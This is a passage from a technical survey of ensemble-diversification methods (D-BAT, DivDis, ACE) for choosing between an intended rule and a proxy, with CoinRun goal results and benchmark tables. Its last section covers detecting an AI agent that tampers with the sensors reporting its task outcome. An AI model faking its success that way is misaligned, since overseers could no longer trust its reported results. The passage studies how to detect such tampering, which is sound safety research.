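|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 12.3 | – | – | 90.2 |
| Digit joined to a clothing photo | 52.9 | – | – | 94.8 |
| Digit joined to a car or truck photo | 50.0 | – | – | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 85.8 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| Camelyon17 (tumor images) | 80.3 | 80.9 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 51.1 |

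On Waterbirds and Camelyon17, choosing one D-BAT model did better than averaging the two. Averaging did better on Office-Home, where there is no known dominant proxy and D-BAT added little. For the colored digits, choosing the right model requires labeled examples that separate color from shape, because two models that fit the training data perfectly look equally good on more data of the same kind.

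#### One bit of information in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the same idea to an agent's goals, using a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation):

1. Train the agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, recording which situations brought a reward.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward.
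3. Use the recordings to produce two hypotheses about the reward. In this case one amounted to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin.
4. Show a person a typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis, and ask which is correct.
5. Train the agent further on the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

They also trained a "prudent" agent, which skipped step 4 and maximized the average of the two hypotheses. They tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

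| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random heights | 55.5 |
| Standard training | 59.1 |
| Average of the two hypotheses | 65.4 |
| Hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.7 |

The standard agent did little better than one that only moved right, because it collected coins mostly when they were in its way. Averaging the hypotheses added about 6 points, and the person's choice, a single bit of information, added about 6 more. Averaging helped because an agent can pursue both goals by fetching the coin and then continuing right. It would be less useful if pursuing one goal ruled out the other.

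The experiment covers one game, and the chosen agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The person's answer helped only because one of the two hypotheses was the intended one. If both had been proxies, neither answer would have been right.

### How often the rules should differ

Forcing models to disagree works only if the developer demands about the right amount of disagreement. DivDis makes the heads' answers independent, so with two evenly balanced labels they differ on half of the unlabeled inputs. D-BAT pushes its models to differ on every unlabeled input. If the intended rule and the proxy differ on 10% of the inputs, both methods force disagreement on inputs where the two rules agree.

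This explains why *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found D-BAT and DivDis so sensitive to the unlabeled data. For a simple task with two input features, the paper proves that D-BAT recovers the intended rule when the proxy is always wrong on the unlabeled inputs, and that a sequential version of DivDis recovers it when the proxy is right half the time. Under the condition where one method succeeds, the other learns a different rule.

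Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a version of ACE for classifiers that lets the developer set the amount. The developer chooses a lower bound on the share of unlabeled inputs where the rules differ. For two heads and two labels, each training step then works as follows:

1. For each unlabeled input, compute the probability that the first head answers 0 and the second 1, and the probability of the reverse.
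2. Select the inputs where each kind of disagreement is likeliest, up to the chosen share.
3. Train the heads toward those opposite answers on the selected inputs only, and toward the true labels on the training data.

The method makes the heads more confident on inputs where they already lean toward different predictions, and it does not act on the other inputs. The share of inputs it acts on rises gradually from zero during training.

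Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with a fully predictive proxy, varying the share of inputs on which the rules differed. DivDis did best when that share was 0.5, and D-BAT when it was 1. ACE with a bound of 0.1 led when the share was 0.1, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 led at 0.5 and above but did badly below that. A developer can look for the right bound by raising it until the validation loss jumps, though Daniels and colleagues set their cutoff partly from knowledge of the test results.

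### When forced disagreement finds the wrong rules

Even with suitable unlabeled data, two ensemble members can differ without either one following the intended rule. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* proves this for tasks with two labels. For n unlabeled inputs, there can be 2n − 1 models that all fit the training data, where any two agree on at most half of the unlabeled inputs and each is right on at most half.

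For example, if the right answer is 1 for each of two inputs, three models could answer (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Any two of them agree on at most one input, and none is right on both. Requiring more diversity does not rule out such a set, so success depends on the network's tendency to learn sensible rules.

That preference varies with the architecture and pretraining. Replacing the best pretrained model with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and a network's ImageNet accuracy did not predict its accuracy on this task. One experiment changed only the unlabeled inputs. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a ResNet-18 reached 56.7%. With the other, they reached 55.4% and 77.0%. The better model therefore depends on the unlabeled data, so a developer can't choose a model before collecting that data.

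The members can also disagree in an easier way, without learning anything about the intended rule. If the unlabeled photographs come from a different camera, for example, the second model can learn to follow the proxy on images from the old camera and contradict it on images from the new one. Pagliardini and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues both acknowledge this weakness. Training members to disagree on supplied unfamiliar inputs also takes a lot of computation, according to Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*.

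### Background knowledge in place of labels

Sometimes the developer knows enough about the problem to choose without any new labels. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on detecting measurement tampering, where an AI agent may interfere with the sensors that report whether it has done its task. In the training data, the sensors are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome" fit the data equally well.

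In this benchmark, tampering only ever makes a bad outcome look good. When the two rules differ, the outcome must be bad, so Daniels and colleagues trained one head to answer "bad" wherever the heads disagreed and used that head as the detector. As a result, the system accepts an outcome as good only when both heads do.

Each method was scored on how well it ranked real successes above faked ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On a dataset about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within 0.01 of the best method, which scored 0.985. On a dataset of generated stories, ACE did better than DivDis and the simpler baselines but did not match the best method, which scored 0.961. The best method looks for traces of tampering in the individual sensors. ACE did not use that information, so it might still work against an agent that leaves no such traces.
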